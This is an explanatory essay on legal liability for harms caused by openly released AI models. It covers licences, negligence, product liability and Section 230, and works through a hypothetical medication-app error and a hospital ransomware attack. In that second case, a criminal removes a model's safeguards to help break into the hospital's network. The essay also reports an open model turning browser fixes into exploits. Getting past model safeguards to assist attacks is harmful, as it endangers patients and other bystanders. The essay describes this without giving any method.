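# Liability for harms from openly released AI models and components

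## What is an openly released model, and who could be sued when it causes harm?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters set by training, anyone may download and run. Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, and Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States, have published such models, mostly free of charge. The releaser, meaning the person or organisation that first publishes a model, usually attaches a licence with a disclaimer that the model comes "as is" and the releaser accepts no liability. When such a model contributes to an injury, lawyers have to work out who is liable in a long chain of companies and individuals, and whether the disclaimer affects the claim of an injured person who never saw it.

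### What goes into a release

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as the likely next word. The weights are the numbers in that function, often billions of them. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers start with roughly random weights, and a training program then repeatedly compares the model's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly each time. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and reading them doesn't reveal a fault the way reading code can reveal a bad line.

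Weights can't run without inference code, the program that passes the user's words through the model. The developer also has the training data and training code that produced the weights. A finished system adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's input) and an application layer of screens, filters and logs. Documentation, often a "model card", describes how the developer built and tested the model.

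*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that each of these parts can be open or closed separately, and its survey of ten leading models supports this. DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights and inference code for R1 and Qwen3 under permissive licences but kept the training data and training code private. Nvidia also published the training code and some of the training data for Nemotron-4 340B. Outsiders could not obtain all the training data for any of the ten models.

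Licences also differ in how much they allow. Permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the model, with few conditions beyond crediting the original. Meta's Llama licence is narrower. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and an accompanying policy lists forbidden uses. The policy gives Meta grounds for complaint against a downloader who ignores it, but no way to find out when someone does.

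How much the releaser publishes also affects who can repair a fault. An outside developer who has only the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. But rebuilding it on a different design requires the original training data, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Open-Access AI* (2024), so a company that discovers a deep flaw may have to go back to the original developer. This can matter in court because much of the argument there is about who could have prevented the harm.

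### Why nobody can recall a model

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. If the developer learns that its chatbot has been encouraging suicidal users, to take an example from Ramakrishnan, it can retrain the model, block certain requests or suspend accounts. The releaser of an open-weight model can test for the same behaviour and train against it before publication, but it can't monitor or correct the copies afterwards. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and the releaser generally doesn't know who has the old one.

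The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The paper also lists benefits of open models. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing power, and build on something that the provider cannot later alter or withdraw. A clinic that wants to keep patient records on site, for example, has good reason to choose an open model. But because the provider cannot withdraw the model, it has no way to recall it if it turns out to be harmful.

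### How capable open models are in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models come mainly from the Chinese companies Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). American firms also publish some. Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in July 2026, as the investor Tunguz (2026) noted.

Estimates of how far these models trail closed ones depend on the test. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by four months on average since January, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag is longer on cybersecurity. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on the cyber index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's own cyber tests, published in July, found a lag of four to seven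 months for slightly older open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The smaller figures may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones.

Even by the larger figures, the systems are capable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

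Foreign companies are harder for an injured person to sue. Someone in Ohio who wants to sue a company in Beijing must first persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction, then collect any damages wherever the company keeps its assets. Defendants closer to home will look more attractive, and there are usually several.

### From releaser to bystander

A typical open model passes through these hands:

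- **The releaser** trains the model and publishes it.
- **The host**, a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub, stores the files and serves the downloads. Releaser and downloaders each accept the host's terms of service.
- **The downstream developer** modifies the model or builds a product on it. Its only dealing with the releaser is normally the licence that came with the files. It may also rent computers from a cloud company under an ordinary paid contract.
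- **The deployer** puts the finished product into service. This may be the downstream developer itself or a customer, such as a clinic, that buys the product and can bargain over who pays if something goes wrong.
- **The user** types the questions, having accepted the deployer's terms.
- **The bystander** never touches the system and has agreed to nothing with anyone in the chain.

Contracts therefore tend to link parties who are next to each other in the supply chain. The user of an app has a contract with the company that runs it and typically none with the releaser, whose name she may not know. She pays for the app, and the releaser of a free model gets none of that money. The releaser may gain in other ways. According to Nobel and colleagues, Meta's free release of Llama put pressure on rivals who charge for access and encouraged outside developers to build on Meta's technology.

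The model may also be only one component among many. A component is any model, software library, dataset or other part that someone else builds into a finished product, and each may have its own releaser and licence. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a business that builds an AI agent on an open model in the cloud. If the agent harms another company, the loss could fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent or the person who gave it the task.

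### The legal routes to compensation

A contract claim is based on a broken promise. The promise may be a warranty, which is an assurance about the quality of what the defendant supplied. The law sometimes adds a warranty to a sale even if nobody wrote it down. The claimant ordinarily needs a contract with the defendant, or a rule that extends the promise to her.

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages without any contract. The most general tort is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to establish four things:

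1. **Duty.** The defendant owed her an obligation to take reasonable care.
2. **Breach.** The defendant fell short of what a reasonable person or company would have done.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without that failure, and the link between them is close enough for the law to count. Courts call this second half "proximate cause", and it turns largely on whether the harm was foreseeable.
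4. **Damage.** She suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Bodily injury qualifies. Purely financial or emotional loss qualifies only in narrower circumstances.

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Breach is likely to be the most expensive element to prove, because the evidence of what testing a developer did is in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan would ease the burden by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model has plainly malfunctioned. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

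Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The rule traditionally applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Some scholars want to extend it to advanced AI. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

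Product liability is the set of special rules that make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm caused by defective products. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- **A manufacturing defect** is a departure from the maker's own design, like a bottle with a crack in it. Liability here is strict. Every intact copy of a model is identical, so the nearest equivalent would be a file that somebody corrupted on the way to the downloader.
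- **A design defect** affects every unit. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger; others look to the safety that an ordinary consumer expects. For a model, the alternative might be different training data or further safety training.
- **A warning defect** is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a risk. A model card that omits a known tendency to get drug doses wrong would be a candidate.

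Claims about design and warnings often resemble negligence claims, since both depend on what a reasonable maker would have done. It is unsettled whether any of these rules apply to AI. According to Ramakrishnan, no state's courts have clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, many free releases may fall outside product liability. The injury suits that Ramakrishnan cites, against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI, do not settle the question for open-weight models, because in those cases the companies ran the chatbots themselves.

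### Two cases

**Case A: the medication app.** A company publishes the weights of a language model on a public host, free, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A firm of five people downloads it, fine-tunes it on pharmacy leaflets and sells a medication-advice app by subscription. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the app whether she can add ibuprofen, and its answer is yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The error could have come from the original weights or the firm's fine-tuning, or the app may never have passed her list of medicines to the model.

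**Case B: the hospital attack.** A criminal downloads the same model, removes the safeguards that made it refuse to help with cyberattacks, and uses it to find a way into a hospital's network. He encrypts the records and demands a ransom. The emergency department turns ambulances away, so one stroke patient reaches treatment an hour late and suffers brain damage. Another patient gets the wrong drug because staff cannot open her file. Neither patient has ever used the model. The hospital also loses money, but that loss raises different legal issues from the patients' injuries.

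| Possible defendant | What the patient in Case A might allege | What the patients in Case B might allege |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser | It published a model with a dangerous weakness on drug interactions and did not test for it or disclose it | It published a model able to assist serious attacks, with safeguards that others could strip out |
| App firm (downstream developer and deployer) | It sold medical advice without adequate testing | Not involved |
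| Criminal | Not involved | He caused the harm deliberately |
| Host | It went on distributing the model after reports of the fault | It went on distributing the model after reports of misuse |
| Cloud company | It ran the app despite knowing of the danger | It rented computers to the criminal and ignored signs of an attack |
| Maker of another component | A faulty dataset or library produced the wrong answer | The hospital's own software contained the hole that let the criminal in |
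| Hospital | Not involved | It left a known weakness unrepaired, or had no workable plan for losing its records |

A lawyer might draft these allegations, but some would probably fail early. The hospital, for example, could answer with an argument that critics of open release make, that attackers adapt faster than defenders can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports the remark that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.

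The defendants nearest the harm may be the least able to pay, or may never be identified. A five-person firm may have no insurance and too few assets to cover the damages it owes, which makes it judgment-proof. The police may never find out who the criminal is. If the releaser is a large company, the claimants' lawyers in both cases will consider suing it, and its lawyers will cite the licence in its defence.

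## What does an "as is" clause in an open licence do, and whom does it bind?

An open licence usually contains two clauses that protect the releaser. In one, the releaser refuses to promise anything about the model's quality, and in the other, it refuses to pay damages. Both can protect it well against claims by a company that downloaded the model. They offer much less protection against claims by an injured person who never accepted the licence, because an agreement between a releaser and a downloader can't waive someone else's right to sue.

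### What the licences contain

The MIT licence states both clauses in two sentences, printed in capital letters. Under the first, the software comes "as is", "without warranty of any kind, express or implied". An express warranty is a promise the supplier made. An implied warranty comes from the law of sales, and the licence excludes three by name: merchantability (the software works as such software ordinarily does), fitness for a particular purpose, and noninfringement (the software doesn't violate anyone else's rights). Under the second, the authors and copyright holders are not liable for "any claim, damages or other liability", in contract, tort or otherwise. *Killjoy Warranties* (2020) paraphrases these terms as telling disappointed users to add what is missing, fix what is broken and keep their complaints to themselves.

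Apache 2.0, the licence in both Case A and Case B, is longer and more careful. Section 7, as reproduced in *License Texts*, repeats "as is" and makes the downloader "solely responsible" for deciding whether the work is suitable to use or redistribute. Section 8 excludes damages under every legal theory, including negligence, except where the law requires liability, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. This exclusion covers only what a contributor might owe "to You", which the licence defines as the person or organisation exercising the permissions it grants, so on its own wording it doesn't cover claims by strangers. The MIT licence has no such wording.

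Companies that write their own licences adapt these clauses to AI. The warranty disclaimer in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, like the one for Llama 3.2, extends to the model's "output and results", which matters because a language model usually does harm through what it writes. Meta's damages clause is narrower than MIT's in one way. According to ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, it covers lost profits and any indirect, special, consequential, incidental, exemplary or punitive damages. It doesn't list ordinary direct damages, so a business with a direct loss could argue that the clause doesn't apply to its claim.

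OpenRAIL licences, which are written for AI models, add a list of forbidden uses. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, copies Apache's two clauses almost word for word. Its forbidden uses include providing medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. If the releaser in Case A had chosen this licence, the app firm would have been in breach from the start.

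### What the clauses do for the releaser

Open licences include a warranty clause because of the law of sales. Nearly every American state has adopted the relevant part of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that covers sales of goods. Under the UCC, a merchant who sells goods automatically warrants that they are merchantable. A seller who knows that the buyer is relying on its expertise may also implicitly warrant that the goods suit the buyer's purpose. Section 2-316 lets sellers exclude both warranties, ordinarily just by using the words "as is". A seller who uses other words to exclude the warranty of merchantability must mention merchantability by name, and a written exclusion must be conspicuous, which is why these clauses are so often in capitals. Canadian law is similar. According to the Government of Canada's *Open First Whitepaper*, Ontario's Sale of Goods Act adds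 implied warranties when someone sells software, and the exclusions in typical open-source licences remove them.

For a free download the clause may be unnecessary, since the UCC defines a sale as a transfer for a price. Even so, *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) observes that essentially all software licences now contain such terms. But the clause can't reliably cancel a specific promise, because under UCC section 2-316 an express warranty prevails over a disclaimer that contradicts it. If a company sold a model by falsely stating that it had passed a test on drug interactions, the words "as is" wouldn't be enough to defeat the buyer's claim.

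The damages clause matters once there is some liability to limit. Suppose a fault in the model forces the app firm in Case A to refund a year's subscriptions. The firm accepted licence terms that make it bear this kind of loss, and an American court would probably enforce those terms. Choi reports that courts have mostly left software disputes to contract law since the mid-1990s, particularly where the only loss is financial. As a result, customers have had little or no remedy.

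Paying customers get similar terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of service of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five companies supplied their services "as is" and excluded most types of damages. Most also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the amount the customer had paid. So it's hard to justify these clauses simply on the grounds that an open model is free.

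### Is a free licence a contract?

A contract in American or English law normally requires consideration, meaning each side gives something of value. A person who downloads a free model pays nothing, so some writers conclude there is no contract. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Software Liabilities and Free Software* (2008) that free software would fall outside a liability regime because its writer and user are not seller and buyer. A law student replied in the comments that tort liability doesn't need a contract.

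The leading American decision on the other side is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project whose free program, DecoderPro, let model-train hobbyists configure the chips in their locomotives. A commercial rival allegedly copied DecoderPro files into its own product without the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The appeal court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that the absence of payment "should not be presumed to mean that there is no economic consideration". A programmer who gives software away may gain market share, a reputation, or free improvements from an expert they have never met.

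That reasoning makes it easier to treat an open licence as a contract, but the court was deciding whether the duty to credit the authors was a condition of the copyright permission or a separate promise (a covenant), not ruling on a disclaimer. Copying without meeting a condition infringes copyright, while breaking a covenant only breaches a contract. The court held that the crediting terms were conditions, partly because the licence granted its rights "provided that" the user met them. A disclaimer is harder to enforce through copyright, because a downloader who follows all the copying rules and then sues over an injury hasn't infringed anyone's copyright. The releaser needs some other reason why the clause should bar the claim.

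If the licence is a contract, the "as is" clause binds the downloader because they agreed to it. If it isn't, the downloader has no contractual warranty to enforce, and the releaser can't rely on a contractual waiver. The releaser could still argue that the downloader knowingly accepted the risk, a defence that tort law recognises without a contract, but it would have to show that the downloader understood the particular danger.

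*Jacobsen* can also count against large releasers, because a company that cites market share and reputation as consideration can't easily describe the same release as a pure gift.

Even where there is consideration, the downloader must also have agreed to the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another federal appeal court refused to hold people to the licence terms of a free browser add-on they had downloaded, because the terms were further down the page than the download button and nothing prompted users to look there. A firm that picks a model from a public host with the licence named beside the files would have trouble arguing that it had no notice of the terms, but a consumer who receives the model inside another product might succeed.

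### When the clause fails against someone who accepted it

Courts in many American states won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. They are even less willing to enforce one for fraud or deliberate harm. In California, whose law governs the Llama licence, section 1668 of the Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. A releaser that found its model recommending dangerous drug combinations and left this out of the model card would risk losing the protection of its "as is" clause.

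The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, would go further. Its principles for software contracts include a warranty that the software has no hidden material defects known to the supplier, and no disclaimer can remove this warranty. But courts don't have to follow the principles, and the warranty applies only to suppliers who take payment.

A court can also refuse to enforce a term because it is contrary to public policy or unconscionable, meaning that it is grossly unfair and the weaker party had little real choice. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital made patients sign before treatment. The patients needed the care and couldn't bargain. Choi cites research finding that courts tend to strike down such waivers when the signer lacks bargaining power. A releaser would answer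 that nobody needs its particular model, and that courts regularly enforce waivers for optional activities such as skiing. That answer is fairly convincing against a software company with a dozen models to choose from, but it would be weaker against a patient whose clinic had chosen the model for her.

Under UCC section 2-719, limiting consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but limiting them for commercial loss is not. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), a man and his sister were hurt when his new car went out of control, and the dealer had restricted its liability in the sales contract. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court called that restriction "immaterial" to strict liability in tort (quoted in *How Should AI Liability Work?*). That ruling helps someone injured by a model only if strict product liability covers models.

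English law makes a similar distinction. A business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses between businesses, a business can use its own standard terms to exclude liability for breach of contract only if the exclusion passes a test of reasonableness, according to Macfarlanes' *Limitation clause excluded a party's liability for loss of profit*. Some open-source licences, such as the Open Software License and the Academic Free License, quoted in *Limitation of Liability*, leave liability for death or injury from negligence in place wherever the law forbids excluding it.

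German law treats a free download much like a gift. Under the German Civil Code, a giver is liable to the recipient only for intent and gross negligence, and for hidden defects only if he fraudulently concealed them. But the code also restricts standard terms, and a blanket exclusion like the MIT licence's is too broad to be valid. A German court would therefore probably strike out the clause and apply the gift rules, which would still protect the releaser reasonably well against claims by the downloader. Those rules can also limit a recipient's tort claim, as the Federal Court of Justice held in 1984 in a case about free potato pulp that made a farmer's cattle ill. However, they apply only between giver and recipient, so they don't limit a claim by a patient who was given nothing.

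Legislatures can override any of these private terms. In California, for example, statutes override much of what a landlord writes into a lease. The EU's new product liability law bars manufacturers from contracting out of it, and some American bills would void waivers in AI contracts. A legislature could also give releasers immunity from claims by people who never agreed to the licence, which no licence can do.

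### Why the clause can't waive a bystander's claim

Suppose a scaffolding company lends a builder a tower on condition that the company will not pay for any damage. A badly welded joint gives way and a pole falls on a pedestrian. The loan agreement may stop the builder from suing the company over lost work, but it does not affect the pedestrian's claim, because she did not agree to it and the builder had no authority to agree for her.

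An open-model licence works in the same way. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a contract can sometimes limit the duty to take reasonable care but does not create it. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Ramakrishnan adds that tort law applies to a new technology automatically, before any legislature has acted. A releaser therefore can't remove the duty by refusing to promise anything.

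If a bystander such as the patient sued for breach of warranty, an "as is" clause could defeat her claim. The UCC extends a seller's warranties to some people who didn't buy the goods, but those warranties are subject to any exclusions the seller made. She could avoid this problem by suing for negligence, but she would then have to prove carelessness.

One English case came close to testing how far MIT's broader wording reaches. Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company, said hackers had taken the keys to Bitcoin worth about $4 billion, and sued software developers to make them change the code and restore its access. Some of the developers relied on the licence. According to Clifford Chance's *Code is Law* (2023), the High Court judge thought the waiver was irrelevant at the jurisdiction stage and unclear in any event. Wolters Kluwer's *Tulip Trading Limited v Bitcoin Association & Others* reports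 that she doubted a reasonable reader would take it to mean that those controlling a network assume no responsibility for it. The Court of Appeal let the claim proceed without considering the clause. Its meaning remains unsettled, so a releaser shouldn't assume that a judge will read it as widely as possible.

### What use the clause still has

A releaser could argue that the clause is at least a warning. Anyone who downloads a model "as is" knows that nobody has vouched for it, and a careful firm will test it before using it to sell medical advice. This matters in negligence because a releaser can reasonably rely, in some cases, on a competent downstream developer to do its own checks. But a standard disclaimer doesn't describe the model's dangers, and the same wording is used for a program that resizes photographs. Choi quotes the observation that modern developers attach the MIT licence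 to their projects "unthinkingly". A model card reporting that the model often misses interactions with blood thinners would be a much better warning, though it would help the patient only if the app firm acted on it.

The clause is more useful for deciding which business ends up paying. Apache's "solely responsible" wording lets the releaser argue that checking was the app firm's job, and in states where juries divide responsibility among defendants, this may reduce the releaser's share. Some licences also contain an indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone for claims made by others. Llama's licensees promise to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Apache's indemnity is narrower and applies when a firm that redistributes the software offers its own customers a warranty or similar protection. Neither indemnity stops the patient from suing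 the releaser, but both allow the releaser to recover the money from the firm afterwards, which is little use if the firm cannot pay.

A releaser might try to bind the patient through the firm's own terms of service. Its licence could require every downstream developer to make users waive their claims against the releaser as well, and American courts sometimes let a company enforce a contract that others made for its benefit. The patient would then have agreed to the waiver, but it would still be subject to the limits on excluding liability for bodily injury, and it couldn't bind anyone who never used the app.

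Releasers can't improve their terms later, either. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which published its WizardLM 2 model under an Apache licence and soon deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already copied the model, and Microsoft could not withdraw their permission to use it. The paper proposes a "modifiable" licence that would let a releaser acting in good faith require an update, ban a use or end the permission altogether, after giving users time to comply. In Case A, this would give the releaser a legal means of stopping the app. It might also give the patient a new argument against the releaser, if the releaser knew about the fault and never used that power.

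### The patients in Case A and Case B

The app firm in Case A downloaded, modified and sold the model under Apache 2.0, so it is the "You" in section 8. The patient is not, because she only typed a question into an app on the firm's servers and exercised no permission under the licence. The clause therefore doesn't bar her negligence claim against the releaser. However, she did accept the firm's terms of service, and if those exclude liability, she will have to rely on the rules against injury waivers to sue the firm.

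Her position would be less clear if the firm had installed the model on her phone. She would have her own copy of the weights, and the releaser could argue that she exercised the licence's permissions by running the model. The releaser would still have to show that she had a fair chance to see the licence, and then persuade a court to enforce the waiver against a claim for physical injury, in her case a bleeding stomach.

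In Case B, the model's "as is" clause might stop the criminal, who is a licensee, from suing the releaser if the model damaged his computer. It doesn't affect the claims of the two patients, who are not licensees. The hospital isn't a party to the model's licence either, although it may have accepted an "as is" clause for the software that contained the security hole. If so, the maker of that software may escape the hospital's claim for lost revenue, but the patients can still sue the maker. They would have to prove negligence, even though a criminal chose to carry out the attack.

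## Why has software mostly escaped product liability in the United States, and is that changing?

Since the 1960s, people injured by a defective car or power tool in the United States have usually been able to claim against the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but people injured by software usually have not. Several separate rules, mostly made by judges, each block some of the claims that could be brought against a software company. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no statute gives software a general exemption. Judges have recently begun to allow more of these claims, but mainly when they concern apps and chatbots that the defendant runs on its own servers.

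### How manufacturers became liable to strangers

In the nineteenth century, an injured person generally needed a contract with the seller to sue over a defective product, a requirement known as the privity rule. New York's highest court abandoned it in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the weak spokes by inspecting it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a carelessly made car is a danger to life, so its manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it should expect to use it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that after this decision even an injured pedestrian could sue.

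MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. California's Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew up and struck his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to complain under its warranty. Justice Traynor replied that the warranty didn't matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when a defective article it puts on the market injures someone.

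Sharkey gives the main reasons courts offered for this rule. The manufacturer is in the best position to test the product. It can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers through insurance or a higher price. And an injured customer would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a factory. The reasons about testing and proof apply fairly well to the developer of an AI model, but the one about spreading costs is harder to apply to a model that nobody pays for.

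Two years after *Greenman*, the American Law Institute adopted the rule in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow although it doesn't bind them. Under this section, a business that sells a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care. According to the official commentary, as in *Vandermark v. Ford*, a disclaimer is no defence to such a claim. If a model counted as a product, an "as is" clause therefore wouldn't protect whoever released it.

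Product liability became less strict again as the claims changed. The early cases mostly involved manufacturing defects. Later claimants argued that a whole design was dangerous, and courts were reluctant to condemn a design without weighing its benefits against its risks, an approach known as a risk-utility test. The Third Restatement (1998) therefore generally required claimants who challenged a design to show a reasonable alternative. According to Sharkey, that requirement has not spread widely, but most courts now use some kind of risk-utility test.

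Most complaints about an AI model would concern its design or its warnings, so the patient in Case A would gain less from calling the model a product today than she would have in 1970. She would still benefit because her lawyers could focus on what was wrong with the model, with less need to reconstruct what its developers did, and the rule against disclaimers would apply.

### Is code a product or information?

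The Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Software is hard to fit into this definition because it is partly a tool and partly a text.

In the leading case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify wild mushrooms and eating a poisonous kind. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability covers tangible things and not the ideas in a book, partly because strict liability might deter authors from publishing. The readers' negligence claim also failed because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. But the court accepted earlier decisions that treated aviation charts as products,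 since pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

The answer about ibuprofen in Case A resembles both the book and the chart. The patient read a sentence of bad advice, as the mushroom pickers did, but the app firm sold her a tool for a particular technical task, which is closer to the chart. The releaser could more easily compare itself with a book publisher than the firm could, because it published a general language model and nobody at the company wrote the sentence. The releaser would have more trouble with the negligence half of *Winter*, because it trained the model itself, whereas Putnam had only published someone else's book.

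*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is a less famous decision, but its facts are closer to an open release. The Arnold Foundation, a charity, had created a scoring formula that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation after a man released under the system allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the formula wasn't a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation hadn't distributed it commercially and because it consisted of information and recommendations. The first reason also matters for free models. The judges worried that strict liability for distributing ideas would conflict with constitutional protections for free speech. The decision isn't binding precedent, but lawyers defending an open release would cite it.

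Courts also exclude services from strict liability, originally to protect professionals such as doctors and accountants, who exercise judgment for each client. Sharkey complains that the cases don't define a service consistently. She would ask instead whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and would treat AI as a product on that ground. Her test would easily cover capable models, but it is a proposal for how judges should decide, and existing law gives a releaser several arguments against it.

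Software inside a physical object has never had the same protection from product liability. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert blamed the software that controlled the car's throttle. The court did not have to decide whether code is a product, because a car clearly is.

### Why most software losses stay outside tort law

When software fails, people usually lose money or time but aren't physically hurt. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally don't allow tort claims for purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the operators of four oil tankers sued the maker of defective turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves. The Supreme Court held that the claim belonged in contract law. A business that buys a turbine can negotiate a warranty, or pay less and accept the risk.

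The rule can also bar claims by people who had no chance to negotiate. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses lost customers when residents moved out. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence, because the possible claims had no clear limit. The hospital in Case B would face the same difficulty if it sued the model's releaser for lost revenue. Its claim might be stronger if a court accepted that its encrypted records were damaged property. The two patients don't have this problem, since both suffered physical harm.

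Business customers could still sue for breach of contract, but their licences excluded most of what they might have recovered. For a while, courts were unsure whether to enforce licence terms that came with boxed software. In 1991 one federal appeals court refused to enforce a warranty disclaimer printed on the packaging. Another upheld a licence inside the box in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), reasoning that a buyer who dislikes the terms can return the software. More courts then followed *ProCD*. Choi dates this shift toward contract law to the mid-1990s.

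In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had supplied a fix to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited the construction company's remedy to the price of the software.

These contract cases don't bind a bystander, for the same reasons an "as is" clause doesn't, but they probably still made a bystander's claim harder. Courts decide what reasonable care means by hearing negligence cases, and for thirty years software customers brought few that got far. Hyperdimensional notes that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a software developer should meet. A patient who sues over a model today can't point to a long line of decisions on how much testing is enough.

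### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post by barring courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of that content. Judges read this broadly, and it became the main defence of social media companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* contrasts this immunity, which came from Congress, with the treatment of other industries, where courts have generally allowed claims about dangerous designs even when defendants warned that the cost would discourage innovation.

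Section 230 immunity doesn't cover a company's own design choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Their sons had died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the app. A federal appeal court let the case go ahead because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of the filter. The ruling only removed the Section 230 defence; it did not find Snap liable, as Hyperdimensional claims.

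A chatbot's developer has a weak argument under Section 230, because the model composes its own answers. Justice Gorsuch made this point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court has not decided the question. In Cases A and B, the host has a much better argument than the releaser. The host stores a file that another company uploaded, and the patients would be blaming the host for distributing that company's content.

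### The 2023 plan to make software vendors pay

The Biden administration tried to change the general rule. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called on the country to "shift liability onto those entities that fail to take reasonable precautions" with their software. The administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop software publishers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract.

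The strategy made an exception for open source. In the passage that Choi quotes, responsibility should not fall on "the open-source developer of a component" that another company builds into a product it sells. The seller would be responsible for the parts it chose. This suits an unpaid programmer who maintains a small library, and Choi mentions a review of legal scholarship that found no article in favour of making open-source developers liable. Read literally, though, the exception would also cover a large company whose free model ends up in a medical app, which in Case A would leave a five-person firm with all the liability.

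The strategy's proposal required legislation, which Congress had not passed when President Biden left office in January 2025, so it created no new right to sue. That month Biden signed an order intended to make companies that sell software to the government submit proof of secure development practices for officials to check. President Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. Whether software becomes subject to product liability now depends mostly on judges and the states.

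### Chatbots and apps as products

The best-known ruling came from a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and that product liability covers neither services nor "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). It also argued that constitutional free speech protections barred the suit.

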